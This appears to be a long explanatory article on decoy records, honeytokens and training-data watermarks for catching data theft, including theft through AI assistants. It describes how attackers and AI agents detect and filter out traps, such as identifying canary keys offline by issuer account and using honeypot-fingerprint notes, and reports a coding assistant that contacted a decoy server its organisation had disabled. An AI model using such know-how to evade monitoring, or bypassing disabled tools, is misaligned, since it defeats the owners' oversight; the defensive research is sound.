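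Some owners can mark all their text instead of repeating one item. They can reword it with the same green-word bias that Ward uses and check whether the suspect model prefers green words when it continues the text. Another method, STAMP, compares the released version with rewordings that the owner has kept private, much as the rank test compares an item with its twins. But the marked text has to make up a fairly large share of the training text. Jovanović and colleagues cite a finding that detection from a model's answers alone requires a 10% share. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) introduced a method that works below 5%.

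Those shares are realistic when a competitor fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. If the company's 10,000 records contain a million tokens, they make up 5% of a fine-tuning set of 20 million tokens. They would make up less than a millionth of the training text of a large general model, which may run to trillions of tokens.

### Why memorable bait is easy to filter out

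Meeus, Shilov and colleagues found that the model memorized improbable sequences better than ordinary sentences. This follows from training, which adjusts the model according to how wrong its prediction of each token was, so random text changes it more. If the model gave the correct token a probability *q*, the training signal to raise that token's score is proportional to 1 − *q*. A word given a probability of 0.9 produces a signal of 0.1, while a random character given a probability of 0.001 produces one of 0.999.

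A random string also makes for a cleaner test, because hardly anything except the planted copies makes it more probable. A sentence such as "the customer lives in Leeds" becomes more probable whenever the model is trained on text about customers or Leeds, and so do similar sentences that were never planted.

But a developer can measure the same improbability, called perplexity, before training and delete any text that scores too high. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this filter on several kinds of planted text, with a threshold high enough to keep all the original text. When they put a random 40-character string in each document, average perplexity rose from 6.7 to 12.7, and the filter removed 10.4% of the 50-word blocks. Their invented documents averaged 7.0, and the filter removed none.

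Invented facts can resolve this conflict, because an ordinary sentence can state a fact that nobody could predict. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, planted passages about a nonexistent thing with several made-up attributes. Each passage can use different words, so it gets past deduplication software and filters for strange text. Models memorized the facts better when there were more passages, or when the passages were longer or mentioned more attributes. They also retained the facts through later stages of training, including training to follow instructions.

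The owner can check for such facts by asking the model questions, without access to its probabilities. Suppose the owner invents a pottery style and picks its home town, inventor and usual colour at random, each from a list of ten. A model that has never read about the pottery has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing all three correctly from the lists. As in the rank test, the owner has to choose at random because a model that has to guess may favour a famous town.

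Even a plausible planted fact needs repeating in some form before a model is likely to memorize it. If the training data contains only one record of the last order by Margaret Hollis, an invented customer, the model will probably not memorize it, although a thief who put the same record in a document store could retrieve it at once. Invented customers are therefore useful for detecting stolen records in a document store, but they are unlikely to reveal that a model was trained on those records unless each customer appears in many orders, complaints and support conversations.

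### When the thief publishes only synthetic text

A competitor might train a model on the stolen records, use it to generate thousands of synthetic ones, and release only those. The company then can't query the model. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether planted text leaves a trace in such records. Its aim is to measure how much synthetic data reveals about the people in the original data, but its method works equally well for detecting planted records.

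Researchers found that synthetic text carries information about the training text. A planted sequence rarely appears in full, so they looked for a statistical trace. One test fits a simple model of word sequences to the synthetic text and checks whether that model gives the planted sequence a higher probability than expected.

Random strings are the best bait when the owner can examine the model itself, but they worked badly here. A model that has memorised a random string is unlikely to produce it when told to write an ordinary customer complaint. Ordinary text is also poor bait, because the model writes similar sentences whether or not it was trained on the bait. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues did better with sequences that begin like the rest of the data and end improbably. The normal opening makes the model likely to start writing similar text, and the improbable ending leaves a trace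 that other training text would not.

For the company, that might mean a complaint that opens like hundreds of others and then describes a very unusual fault. A filter that scores whole documents could miss it because the normal opening lowers the average score, but one that scores short blocks might catch the ending. The company would also need a large sample of the synthetic records, since a handful is unlikely to show such a faint trace.

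## What a sound trap requires

Bait meant for a training set has to be odd enough for a model to memorise but ordinary enough to pass a filter. Other traps involve similar conflicts. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues listed seven properties a decoy should have in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009), and warned that the more tempting a decoy is, the more likely its owner is to mistake it for a real file. They wrote about insiders, but the properties also suit decoys used with an assistant, because an assistant gives strangers an insider's access.

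### Seven properties

Bowen and colleagues define the properties as probabilities. For believability, they imagine giving an attacker one real document and one decoy and asking which is real. A decoy is perfect if

*P*(the attacker picks the real document) = 1/2,

which is what guessing would achieve. Flatness extends this test to many items seen together. The table puts all seven tests into words and applies them to Margaret Hollis, one of the company's 50 invented customers.

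| Property | Test | For Margaret Hollis's record |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | An attacker can only guess which document is real | It has the same fields, gaps and typing errors as real records |
| Enticing | An attacker picks it as often as the documents they came for | It shows large orders |
| Conspicuous | It takes few steps to bring into view | Likely questions retrieve it |
| Detectable | Misusing it nearly always raises an alarm | Her email address works and someone monitors the mailbox |
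| Variable | Knowing some decoys doesn't help to spot the next one | It shares no phrase or email domain with the other 49 |
| Non-interfering | Legitimate users reach real documents as often as before | Honest answers and sales totals stay correct |
| Differentiable | Legitimate users can always tell that it is a decoy | Staff can check her name somewhere the assistant can't |

A decoy may not always need to be convincing. Bowen and colleagues point out that an attacker may have to open a decoy to judge it, and opening it can be enough to raise the alarm. Similarly, an assistant's software fetches a record before the attacker has seen any of it, so a check on the outgoing answer can catch even a clumsy fake. The mailbox needs a more convincing fake, because a thief is unlikely to write to Margaret Hollis without believing she is real.

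Bait can be tempting and easy to find and still raise no alarm. Bowen and colleagues put files with names such as "credit card" and "stolen passwords" on decoy machines and posted logins for the machines in online forums. In the first week, 20 people visited, and nearly all of them opened decoys among their first few files, but only five set off an alarm. The machines lacked the software to open documents that send an alert when opened, so a visitor generally had to try one of the planted passwords to trigger an alarm. Some visitors were probably just curious.

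A common kind of canary document alerts its owner through a link to a remote image, which Word fetches when someone opens the file. Software that indexes a document store for search usually keeps only the text, so a thief who receives a passage from the index doesn't trigger the link. Bait in a document store therefore has to be part of the text, such as a name, an email address or a key.

Designers can easily forget to vary their decoys. If the same sentence appears in 100 decoys, Bowen and colleagues warn, an attacker can find them all by searching for it. Fifty invented customers with addresses at one company-owned domain have the same weakness, as does the sample key in Canari's instructions, which contains the word "CANARI". Bowen and colleagues used ordinary Gmail accounts for some of their bait. A script logged in to each account and looked for recent visits from unfamiliar network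 addresses. It also raised an alarm if it couldn't log in, since a thief might have changed the password, as one visitor did.

### A list the assistant cannot read

Bowen and colleagues want decoys to be obvious to their owner but not to a thief. This is harder with an assistant, because the same model answers both. A salesperson needs to know that Margaret Hollis is invented before trying to phone her, but if her record contains a note marking it as a decoy, the model will read the note and may repeat it to a thief. Telling the model never to mention her would put her name in the system prompt, which a thief can extract. And if the model obeyed, her record would never leave the company, so it could not reveal a theft.

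The company can instead keep a list of the decoys' record numbers in a system that the assistant cannot query. The staff's customer screen can use the list to mark decoys, and the accounts department can use it to leave them out of sales totals and mailings. The assistant's search software can also use the list to log any decoy that an employee's question retrieves and remove it before the results reach the model. The software leaves decoys in when the question comes from the public website.

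A thief with a stolen employee login would then take no decoys, although the log would still show that the searches had found some. An employee who asks the assistant whether Margaret Hollis is a real customer won't get a useful answer and has to look her up on the staff screen.

The list now needs as much protection as a password. Bowen and colleagues compared decoys to encryption, where an attacker may know the method but not the key. They considered it an open problem to keep that secrecy against a highly privileged attacker. A shared folder would be a poor place for the list, because an agent that can read the folder can read the list.

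### How many decoys a thief will meet

Suppose a store contains *N* records, of which *D* are decoys, and a thief takes *n* at random. The chance of taking at least one decoy is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. Turning the approximation round gives the number of decoys needed for a chosen *P*:

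*D* ≈ ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *n*/*N*).

| Records taken out of 10,000 | Chance of meeting one of 50 decoys | Decoys needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | about 1,500 |
| 100 | 40% | about 300 |
| 200 | 64% | about 150 |
| 500 | 92% | about 60 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | about 30 |

For a 95% chance of catching someone who takes 20 records, the company would have to make about 15% of its customers fake.

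A stolen decoy does not always raise an alarm. If each one raises an alarm with probability *ε*, the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − *εn*/*N*)^*D*. If a thief takes 1,000 records but writes to only a tenth of the customers, *ε* is 0.1 and the chance of detection falls from 99.5% to about 40%.

The right density also depends on how tempting the decoys are. In the student-banker experiment, which Landsborough and colleagues attribute to Shabtai and co-authors, 20% of the loan applications were fake, and the fakes exposed every diverted loan. Students who chose at random would have been caught less often. One who diverted three applications would have picked at least one fake only 49% of the time, and one who diverted ten would have done so 89% of the time. The fakes did better than chance probably in part because they offered large commissions, which gave students who wanted the money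 a reason to choose them. Landsborough and colleagues give a result only for the 20% density, so it is unclear whether 5% would have been enough.

### Search results are not a random sample

The table applies to random theft, as when someone copies part of a database without looking. It also applies to the theft of a particular group, such as all 200 customers in Leeds, if the company has scattered its decoys at random. The company can do better by putting one decoy in every group of 200, so that a thief who takes all the Leeds customers is certain to get one.

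An assistant rarely hands over a whole group of records at once. A typical retrieval system represents each question and each record as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then fetches the few records closest to the question, perhaps five. A decoy must therefore resemble something people ask about, or it will never come up, however many records the thief collects. But if it resembles too many questions, it will also turn up in answers to honest users. Kwok and colleagues saw some of this in a small collection, where planted passages changed the search results for about a tenth of ordinary questions.

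Thieves and honest users tend to ask different questions. A customer asks about her own order, and support staff usually type a name or an order number. Someone copying the store asks for lists, such as everyone in Leeds or everyone who bought a drill. Margaret Hollis's record should therefore show a Leeds address and many drill purchases, but have a name and order numbers that nobody has a reason to type. If managers often ask which customers complained last month, her record shouldn't include a complaint.

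The company can test the decoys before relying on them. Bowen and colleagues suggest running searches an attacker might try and counting how often decoys appear in the top ten results. The company should also run a sample of its genuine questions. Suppose decoys appear for 30% of the simulated attack searches and 0.2% of the genuine questions. An assistant that handles 10,000 genuine questions a day would fetch decoys for about 20 of them, too many to treat each as a theft.

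Waiting for two decoys in one conversation before raising an alarm greatly reduces false alarms. If the questions are independent, ten sweeping requests bring up decoys at least twice about 85% of the time, while ten genuine questions do so in about one in 5,600 conversations. Real questions in one conversation are often related, so false alarms are probably more common than that. The company also needs to repeat the test whenever it changes its search software, because the new software may rank the same records differently.

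### Software that tests every key it finds

Makers of honeytokens often promise no false alarms. Canari's demonstration labels a match "a confirmed prompt injection attack", and Munirathinam claims perfect precision for his fake tools. The promise is reasonable as far as accidental matches are concerned. A string of 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a million answers of 2,000 characters contain about two billion places where it could appear. Even if the answers were entirely random hexadecimal characters, the chance of a match anywhere in them would be about one in nine billion. An eight-character string would match about once in two million such answers, so the longer string is worth using.

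False alarms mostly come from software and people handling the bait for innocent reasons. GitHub can scan the code it hosts for exposed passwords and keys. When it finds what looks like an AWS or Slack key, it checks whether the key is active by trying to use it, which sets off the alarm if the key is planted, according to Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* Thinkst also says that a Palo Alto Networks security product sets off alarms in decoy documents when it opens suspicious PDFs in an isolated environment. Thinkst's *Incidents* also lists help articles on alerts from Microsoft Defender, Avast and ServiceNow.

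Thinkst adds a note to alerts that appear to come from one of these programs, and its customers can choose to ignore future alerts from GitHub's scanner. Ignoring every alert from a familiar program would be dangerous, because Thinkst also adds these notes for TruffleHog, and a TruffleHog key test exposed the intruder at Grafana. A company that runs TruffleHog itself should ignore only the alerts that match its own scans in time and network address.

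Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* says monitored web addresses cause the most false alarms of any bait, because people click on links, and software that tests code or indexes documentation fetches any address it finds. Even sharing a link in a chat can trigger an alarm without anyone clicking, as Null Byte, a hacking tutorial site, describes happening when Skype's servers fetched links to generate previews. An alarm on every read of a decoy record would also go off at each nightly backup, unless the company exempts the backup program's account or sets the alarm to go off only when someone uses the record's contents.

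AI agents are a new source of innocent contact with decoys. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of AI coding agents' actions that the company's security software blocked on customers' machines. Attempts to reach stored credentials made up 56.2% of the blocks, counted by machine. In one case, which Sophos considers almost certainly harmless, an agent automating a browser decrypted the browser's saved credentials. The 56.2% is a share of blocked actions, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would touch a decoy. But Tracebit, which sells decoys, accepts that a customer's own approved agents will eventually set one off.

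Switching a decoy off in an agent's settings, as Zeltser does with his decoy server, may not stop the agent from contacting it. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose organisation had disabled all such servers. The assistant read the configuration file anyway and contacted the decoy with ordinary web commands. Thinkst's version can send an alert only when someone calls a fake tool, which reduces false alarms but misses an intruder who only looks at the list of tools.

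### What no alarms in 485 runs allows

The 485 harmless runs in which Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield raised no alarm still allow a false-alarm rate of up to 0.79%. A company whose agent does a million harmless tasks a year could therefore see as many as

1,000,000 × 0.0079 = 7,900 false alarms.

Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 1,300 hours. The true number could also be zero, and 485 runs are too few to tell.

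Suppose 100 attacks accompany the million harmless tasks and the trap catches all of them. With 7,900 false alarms, only one alarm in 80 would be genuine. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, there would be ten false alarms, and about 91% of alarms would be genuine. Rassul and Rashid would need about 384,000 independent runs without an alarm to show a rate that low by the same method. A company is more likely to learn its rate by running the trap for a few months with no automatic response and investigating every alarm.

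### Keeping decoys in working order

A fake cloud key must not give access to anything, and giving it no permissions is not enough. Tracebit points out that in Amazon's cloud, another resource can have its own rule that grants the key access. The company setting the trap should therefore attach a rule to the key that explicitly denies everything. Amazon does not let customers block the request that identifies a key's owner, so a thief can always make it. This is useful because TruffleHog made that request at Grafana.

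The company also has to decide how long a key should work. A permanent key can reveal a theft years later, but if a two-year-old key is used, the theft could have happened at any time since the key was created. Amazon's temporary keys last at most 36 hours, which narrows down when the theft happened but gives no warning if the thief waits until the key has expired. Tracebit recommends replacing keys regularly and automatically, since decoys that staff place by hand soon become outdated.

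Fake customer records need replacing too. A customer whose last order was in 2024 will look odd in a database full of recent orders, and anyone who has identified her as a decoy can avoid her record. When the company removes the record, it should keep her mailbox open and her name on the watch list, because data stolen before then may resurface years later.

Invented customers need the same notes on owner and location as planted keys, plus the date the company planted them. If the only employee who knows that Margaret Hollis is fake leaves the company, everyone else will take her for a real customer. Canari keeps a register of its decoys on the user's machine and has a command for replacing old ones. Tracebit warns against putting sensitive details in a fake key's account name, because anyone who holds the key can read them.

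Grafana Labs also advises setting off a few tokens on purpose to check that the alerts arrive, since a broken monitor produces no alerts. Telling staff about the decoys reduces accidents, but Grafana Labs warns that it can also tip off an attacker. That risk may be small, because in *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016), Shabtai and co-authors told some participants in advance that the database contained monitored fakes, and these participants behaved no differently from the others. However, the participants were standing in for employees, and an outsider who read the same announcement might be more careful.

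### Invented people and real ones

A company should not base a decoy on a real person, even though a real name could pass the phone-directory check that Bowen and colleagues expect from a moderately skilled attacker. A thief might send that person fraudulent mail, and a false record of debts or illnesses could harm them if it leaked. Data-protection law in Britain and the European Union covers identifiable living people. An entirely fictitious customer should fall outside it, though a record that happens to match a real person may not.

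Almost any plausible name belongs to somebody, so the company should check that the combination of name, town and date of birth doesn't match a real person. It should also control every contact detail. It can open the mailbox itself and rent the phone line and postal address. Phone numbers reserved for film and television are safe, but an attacker may recognise them.

The same rule applies to financial bait. A made-up card number may be someone's real card. Bowen and colleagues got their decoy bank logins from a bank that had agreed to monitor them, and they were starting to use single-use card numbers, which some card companies issue to their customers.

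### A response that staff can undo

Thieves can try a stolen key within ten seconds, as hrbrmstr's decoy servers showed. The alert for one of Thinkst's Amazon keys may take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive, according to Zeltser. If the company waits for an employee to read it, the thief has even longer to use any real keys stored beside the fake one. The company therefore has good reason to respond automatically, but to keep that response mild because there could be many false alarms.

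The company can do both if it automates only steps that are easy to reverse. It can pause one user's access to customer records or deactivate the real keys near the bait, and staff can restore either if the alarm was false. *Optional Traps* (2026) studies fake credentials together with the withdrawal of access after an alert. Deleting an account or accusing a customer of theft should wait until someone has looked at the evidence.

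Reversible steps also limit the damage from alarms that an attacker sets off deliberately. An attacker who knows that Margaret Hollis is a decoy can email her name to an employee, whose assistant may repeat it in a summary and set off the alarm. If the company closes accounts automatically, the attacker can lock out its staff one by one. If the company only pauses access until someone has checked, it loses a few minutes to each email.

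## Whether attackers can tell bait from real data

An attacker who knows that Margaret Hollis is a decoy can use her name to set off false alarms, but most thieves would leave her out. The detection rates for the company's 50 invented customers are based on the assumption that a thief can't identify the decoys and leave them out. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on passwords, where it is easy to check whether a guess was right.

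### One real password among twenty

Websites normally store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who copies the file can often unscramble many of them. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing false passwords beside each real one. A thief who unscrambles the file then finds, say, 20 passwords for every account and has to choose one to log in with. A separate server, the honeychecker, records which password is real and raises an alarm when somebody tries a false one. Companies need such an alarm because they take an estimated seven to fifteen months, on average, to discover a stolen password file.

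How well this works depends on flatness. If each account has *k* passwords, one of them real, the scheme is perfectly flat when even the best attacker's chance of picking the real one is

*P*(real) = 1/*k*.

If a thief can't tell a real password from 19 decoys, the first login attempt has a 5% chance of using the real one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. A scheme whose decoys are easier to spot is called ε-flat if no attacker's chance of picking the real password exceeds ε.

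An attacker can beat 1/*k* by working out which password a person would have chosen. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of real users who choose the password *x*, and *q*(*x*) the share of false passwords that come out as *x*. If the software generates the false passwords independently, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*x* is the real one) ∝ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Suppose an account stores two passwords, "liverpool1" and "liverpool7", one real and one that the software made by changing the real one's last digit at random. The software is equally likely to turn either password into the other, but if ten times as many people choose "liverpool1", an attacker who picks it will be right ten times out of eleven. The scheme is flat only if the software produces each password as often as people choose it.

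Another option is to randomise part of the real data instead of perfecting the false data. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (Reti, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant by Juels and Rivest that adds three random digits to every user's password and makes honeywords that differ only in those digits. An attacker can't tell which digits are real because no person chose them, but users have to remember the extra digits. The company could also assign its customer numbers at random. If it assigns them in order, 50 decoys created on one afternoon will have consecutive numbers, whereas random numbers wouldn't show that the decoys were created together.

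The methods that leave users' own passwords unchanged did much worse. In *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) attacked four of them with software trained on leaked passwords. According to Reti and colleagues, the software picked the real password between 29% and 33% of the time on average, about six times the rate of random guessing. A thief using it would still set off the alarm on about 70% of first attempts.

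In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2024), Huang, Bauer and Reiter assumed a better-informed attacker than earlier work had, one who knows the passwords that the same people use on other sites. This is realistic, since a 2020 report counted more than 15 billion stolen logins in circulation. For passwords that people choose themselves, they found that no existing generator kept false alarms near zero while also keeping the thief's chance of escaping the alarm near 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of honeywords. The two aims probably conflict because a honeyword that resembles someone's other passwords is harder to spot, but a stranger who has never seen the file might also guess it and set off a false alarm.

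How hard it is to tell bait from real records depends on what else an attacker can look up. Many real customers appear in other companies' leaked data, but Margaret Hollis, an invented customer, does not. Plenty of real people don't either, so her absence is by itself only weak evidence that her record is bait.

### Bait written by a language model

Attackers can recognize bait by its content, its issuer or its setting. The content of a decoy password, for example, may look wrong because few people would choose it. Language models seemed likely to produce more believable decoys because they have learned from so much human writing. Reti and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the names, birth dates and other details of 1,000 people whose passwords had leaked from the website ClixSense, and asked for 20 likely passwords for each person. They then hid each person's real password among 19 of these. A scaled-down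 version of Wang and colleagues' attack picked the real password 15.15% of the time, about half its success rate against decoys made by older methods.

In the main test by Reti and colleagues, the attacker could fail 500 logins before the website shut down, and found between 117 and 158 real passwords, depending on how the researchers worded their request to the model for fake ones. They calculate that random guessing under the same rules would find about 27, so the attack did roughly four to six times better than chance. This baseline doesn't support their description of ChatGPT as close to a perfect solution. They used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. A newer model may well write more convincing fake passwords, but an attacker can also use a newer model to pick them out.

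Fake configuration files and keys can go wrong in more ways than a fake password. Weinberg (2026) argues in *PHANTOM* that they usually look false because they contain nothing specific to the company. His software inserts the company's own domain, service names and database addresses. For a payments firm, for example, it gives a fake key an account name that mentions the firm's payments service instead of a generic name such as "admin".

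Weinberg compared 32 of these decoys with 32 made from ordinary templates. The combined chance that three scanners would flag a decoy fell from 39% to 13%, and what he calls human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%. These figures are much weaker than they look, because no person judged the decoys and the scanners are simulations. The acceptance score is a formula that gives more than half its weight to how well the text fits the company. One scanner looks for nine generic phrases, such as "example.com", and another, which stands in for a trained classifier, measures how many company-specific terms the text contains. The software that generates the decoys inserts those terms, so much of the improvement is built in.

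The fake Amazon keys also have an error that the test missed. Weinberg's recipe puts 17 random characters after the opening "AKIA", and his format check accepts that length, but a genuine key identifier has 16. A thief could reject these keys on length alone. A made-up key also would not alert anyone, because Amazon never issued it, so the company would need to use a live token instead. The basic advice is still sensible, since a decoy that uses the same names as the real files around it gives a thief less to notice.

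### A key that shows who issued it

An attacker can recognise a live token by the organisation that issued it, even if the token looks right in every other way. The best-documented case is Thinkst's free Amazon keys. The account name behind each key contained "canarytokens.com", but a thief had to ask Amazon for the name, and the request set off the alarm. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) argues that recognising a token matters only if the attacker can do it without triggering an alert.

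In 2018 the security company Rhino Security Labs showed that a thief could discover that one of Thinkst's Amazon keys was bait without alerting Thinkst. Thinkst detects the use of a key by checking Amazon's log of requests, but a few Amazon services left certain requests out of the log and returned error messages that revealed the account behind the key. Amazon slowly fixed the faults that people reported, but it kept adding services, and any new one might have the same fault.

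Thinkst responded in 2022 by also checking a report from Amazon that shows when each key was last used and on which service, including uses that the log misses. Thinkst's software sends an alert if the report shows a later use than the log. The report is available only once every four hours and contains no network address, so these alerts may be late and reveal little about the thief. But a use that appears only in the report suggests that somebody is deliberately avoiding the log.

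This safeguard can't detect a thief who never contacts Amazon. In October 2023 the researcher Tal Be'ery showed that a key's visible identifier contains the number of the Amazon account that issued it. The following February, *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, 2024) reported that about 500 free keys had come from only about half a dozen Thinkst accounts. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, added those account numbers to its program TruffleHog. The program could then recognise recent free keys offline, which leaves no trace in the log or the report.

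Ayrey acknowledges that this makes the free keys less effective against a sophisticated attacker. He argues that attackers would have found the method anyway, and that defenders benefit too, because a company can now search its own code for exposed keys without setting off alarms.

Companies can avoid the problem by using keys that don't come from a well-known issuer. Thinkst's self-hosted tokens and its paid ones, which Grafana used, are protected from this method. Truffle Security chose not to list the accounts behind the paid ones. Thinkst can also open new accounts for its free keys, but Ayrey says a list like his is easy to keep up to date.

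It is unclear how many thieves check the issuer before trying a key. The ones who tried hrbrmstr's decoy keys within seconds may not have checked. But those keys came from Tracebit, so comparing them with Thinkst's accounts would not have exposed them as decoys.

### Machines that look staged

Convincing bait can also turn up in an implausible place. Reti and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write robots.txt files that included folders that would tempt an attacker. These files tell search engines which parts of a website to ignore. The researchers give the example of a pet-food shop whose file mentions nuclear power codes, and found similar oddities in ChatGPT's files. In *Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), AI agents attacked decoy services in a laboratory. In 20 runs, the agent looked up the name of the machine it was attacking, which contained the word "trap".

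Most research on how attackers recognize bait concerns honeypots, because a whole decoy machine has more ways to look wrong than a record does. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes an early program called Honeypot Hunter, which detected fake relay servers when they reported making connections that never arrived. Language models now help defenders produce varied and believable replies, but a decoy that generates no real traffic can still be exposed in the same way.

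Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, measured how much an AI agent gains from knowing the clues in advance. They built an attacking agent, Rouxii, ran it on three freely available models, and had it scan 11 arrangements of real and fake services 12 times. One version received only the raw scan results. The other also received notes on which results are typical of three well-known honeypot programs, and a rule for classifying them. Rouxii identified 979 of 1,008 decoys (97%) with this extra information and 189 (19%) without it.

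The same telltale results appeared in nearly every scan in both versions, so the models usually had the evidence but failed to interpret it. When they spotted a decoy without the notes, it was often because something contradicted their general knowledge, such as a login that accepted nonsensical names and passwords.

The 97% partly reflects the design of the test. About six in seven of the decoys belonged to fake industrial equipment, and the network contained no real industrial equipment, so an agent that called every such service fake would have scored 100% on them. Only SSH, a service for logging in to a machine remotely, came in real and fake versions, so the SSH results are a fairer measure of what the notes achieve. The notes still raised recognition of the fakes there from 68% to 98%, and cut how often the agent called the real service fake from 7 in 142 to 1 in 142.

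The notes worked because thousands of people install the same honeypot programs, and other researchers had already published those programs' quirks. No one has published a list of quirks for one company's invented customers, but someone could if the company makes all 50 with one program and then sells or shares that program. Pasquini and colleagues call deception a depreciating asset because a technique becomes less effective as it becomes public.

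Some agents can screen out honeypots before they attack. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini a small budget and a choice of 20 machines to break into, eight of them honeypots. Before attacking, the agent used a tool that compared each machine's responses with those of known honeypots and real systems. The tool rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the 12 real machines. Twelve machines are too few to show that the tool would rarely reject a real one, since the result is consistent with a true error rate of up to 22%.

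After breaking in, the agent used another tool to decide whether to stay. The tool correctly classified all 16 test machines and cut the average cost of entering a honeypot from 50 cents to about 4 cents. But it relied heavily on whether a machine could send data out, which the researchers had allowed on the real machines and blocked on the honeypots. A company that also blocks outgoing connections from its real servers would remove much of that clue.

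The savings helped the agent only modestly. With $5 to spend, it broke into an average of 3.66 real machines, compared with 3.00 for an agent that divided its money equally and 2.33 for one that chose at random. With $1, all three averaged 0.33. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

### What a filter gains the attacker

Suppose a thief has 1,000 stolen credentials, of which 50 (5%) are bait. A filter removes 90% of the bait and also, by mistake, 10% of the real credentials. That leaves 5 bait credentials and 855 real ones, so bait makes up about 0.6% of what survives. In general, if *d* is the original share of bait, *r* the share of bait that the filter removes and *f* the share of real items that it removes, the share of bait among the survivors is

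*d*′ = *d*(1 − *r*) / [*d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)],

and the chance of setting off at least one alarm in *n* uses is about 1 − (1 − *d*′)^*n*.

A thief who uses 20 unfiltered credentials has a 64% chance of setting off an alarm, and the filter cuts this to 11%. The table adds two filters that perform as well on credentials as the researchers' tools did on machines: the tool that Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues' agent used before attacking, and Rouxii with its notes.

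| Bait removed | Real credentials removed | Bait among survivors | Chance of an alarm in 20 uses | In 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 50% | None | 2.6% | 41% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 11% | 44% |
| 97% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3% | 15% |

A filter therefore helps a careful thief who needs a few credentials much more than one who wants to use hundreds. Planting more bait can compensate, but against the filter that removes 90%, the company would have to make about 32% of its credentials fake to restore the original 64%.

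The formula assumes that the filter misses bait at random. A filter that recognises the issuer instead removes every key from a listed account and none from other accounts. If all of a company's fake keys come from one listed account, the thief can avoid them all, however many there are. Using several issuers, including at least one that no public tool recognises, is a better defence than adding more keys from a single issuer.

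The calculation also assumes that an attacker leaves suspected bait alone, but AI agents didn't always do so in experiments cited in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026).

### What suspicion costs

Defenders sometimes reply that recognition matters less than it seems, because an attacker who suspects a trap has to slow down. The main evidence is the Tularosa study, which Cordeiro and colleagues summarise. It tested 130 professional red-teamers, who are hired to attack their clients' systems. The researchers gave some of them networks with decoys and warned some that there might be deception. The warning alone made participants progress less and work harder, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues also cite a questionnaire with 47 participants, in which the presence of deception reduced the chance of finding a real weakness by about 22%.

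These results suggest that a company can benefit from announcing that it uses decoys, as long as it keeps secret which records are fake. But the student bankers in Shabtai and co-authors' experiment behaved no differently when they knew about the fake records. A red-teamer must choose among many possible ways in and may waste days on a wrong one, whereas the bankers had little to investigate when choosing a loan. Someone copying customer records through an assistant is probably more like the bankers.

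A warning about bait may hinder software attackers too. Cordeiro and colleagues asked Rouxii what it would do next, then told it that honeypots were present and asked again. After the warning, the version with the notes avoided 40% of the targets it had planned to attack, and the version without them avoided 23%. These figures combine real and fake services, so they don't show how much of the change came from avoiding real targets and how much from avoiding bait.

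An agent can also check its suspicions far more cheaply than a person can. A red-teamer may spend an afternoon on a doubtful server, but the agent that Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues tested gave up on a honeypot after spending about 4 cents. The researchers suggest judging honeypots partly by how much an attacker must spend to reach a confident decision. By that measure, many current honeypots would cost an AI-driven attacker very little.

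A suspicious thief also throws away some real data. The filter in the example discards 95 working credentials, which hardly matters to a thief who still has 855. It matters more when the company has only one key to its customer database, because the thief then has a 10% chance of discarding the only item worth stealing. Suspicion therefore protects a rare item better than it protects data with many usable records, such as a list of 10,000 customers.

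### Invented customers in a document store

None of these experiments tested decoy records that an attacker reaches through an assistant. Cordeiro and colleagues tested whole machines, as did Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues. Reti and colleagues measured passwords and website files, and Weinberg scored credentials. The nearest evidence comes from HoneyGen, an earlier program by Bercovitch and co-authors that learns rules from a real database and uses them to invent similar records. Reti and colleagues report that human observers could not tell HoneyGen's records from real ones. Those observers were not using language models, which can compare thousands of records for small regularities.

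Flatness also means something slightly different for customer records. A thief with a password file has to find the one real password among 20, but a thief with the customer file has to find the few fake records among almost entirely real ones. The 50 decoys are flat if, after studying any record, the thief still has no better estimate than a 0.5% chance that it's fake.

Even a modest clue to which records are decoys can make a theft much harder to detect. Suppose a database of 10,000 customer records includes 50 decoys, and that 80% of the decoys have unusually tidy order histories, compared with 4% of real customers. A thief who drops every tidy record loses only 398 real customers but removes 40 decoys, which leaves 10 decoys among 9,562 records. The chance that 500 records stolen at random include a decoy then falls from 92% to about 42%.

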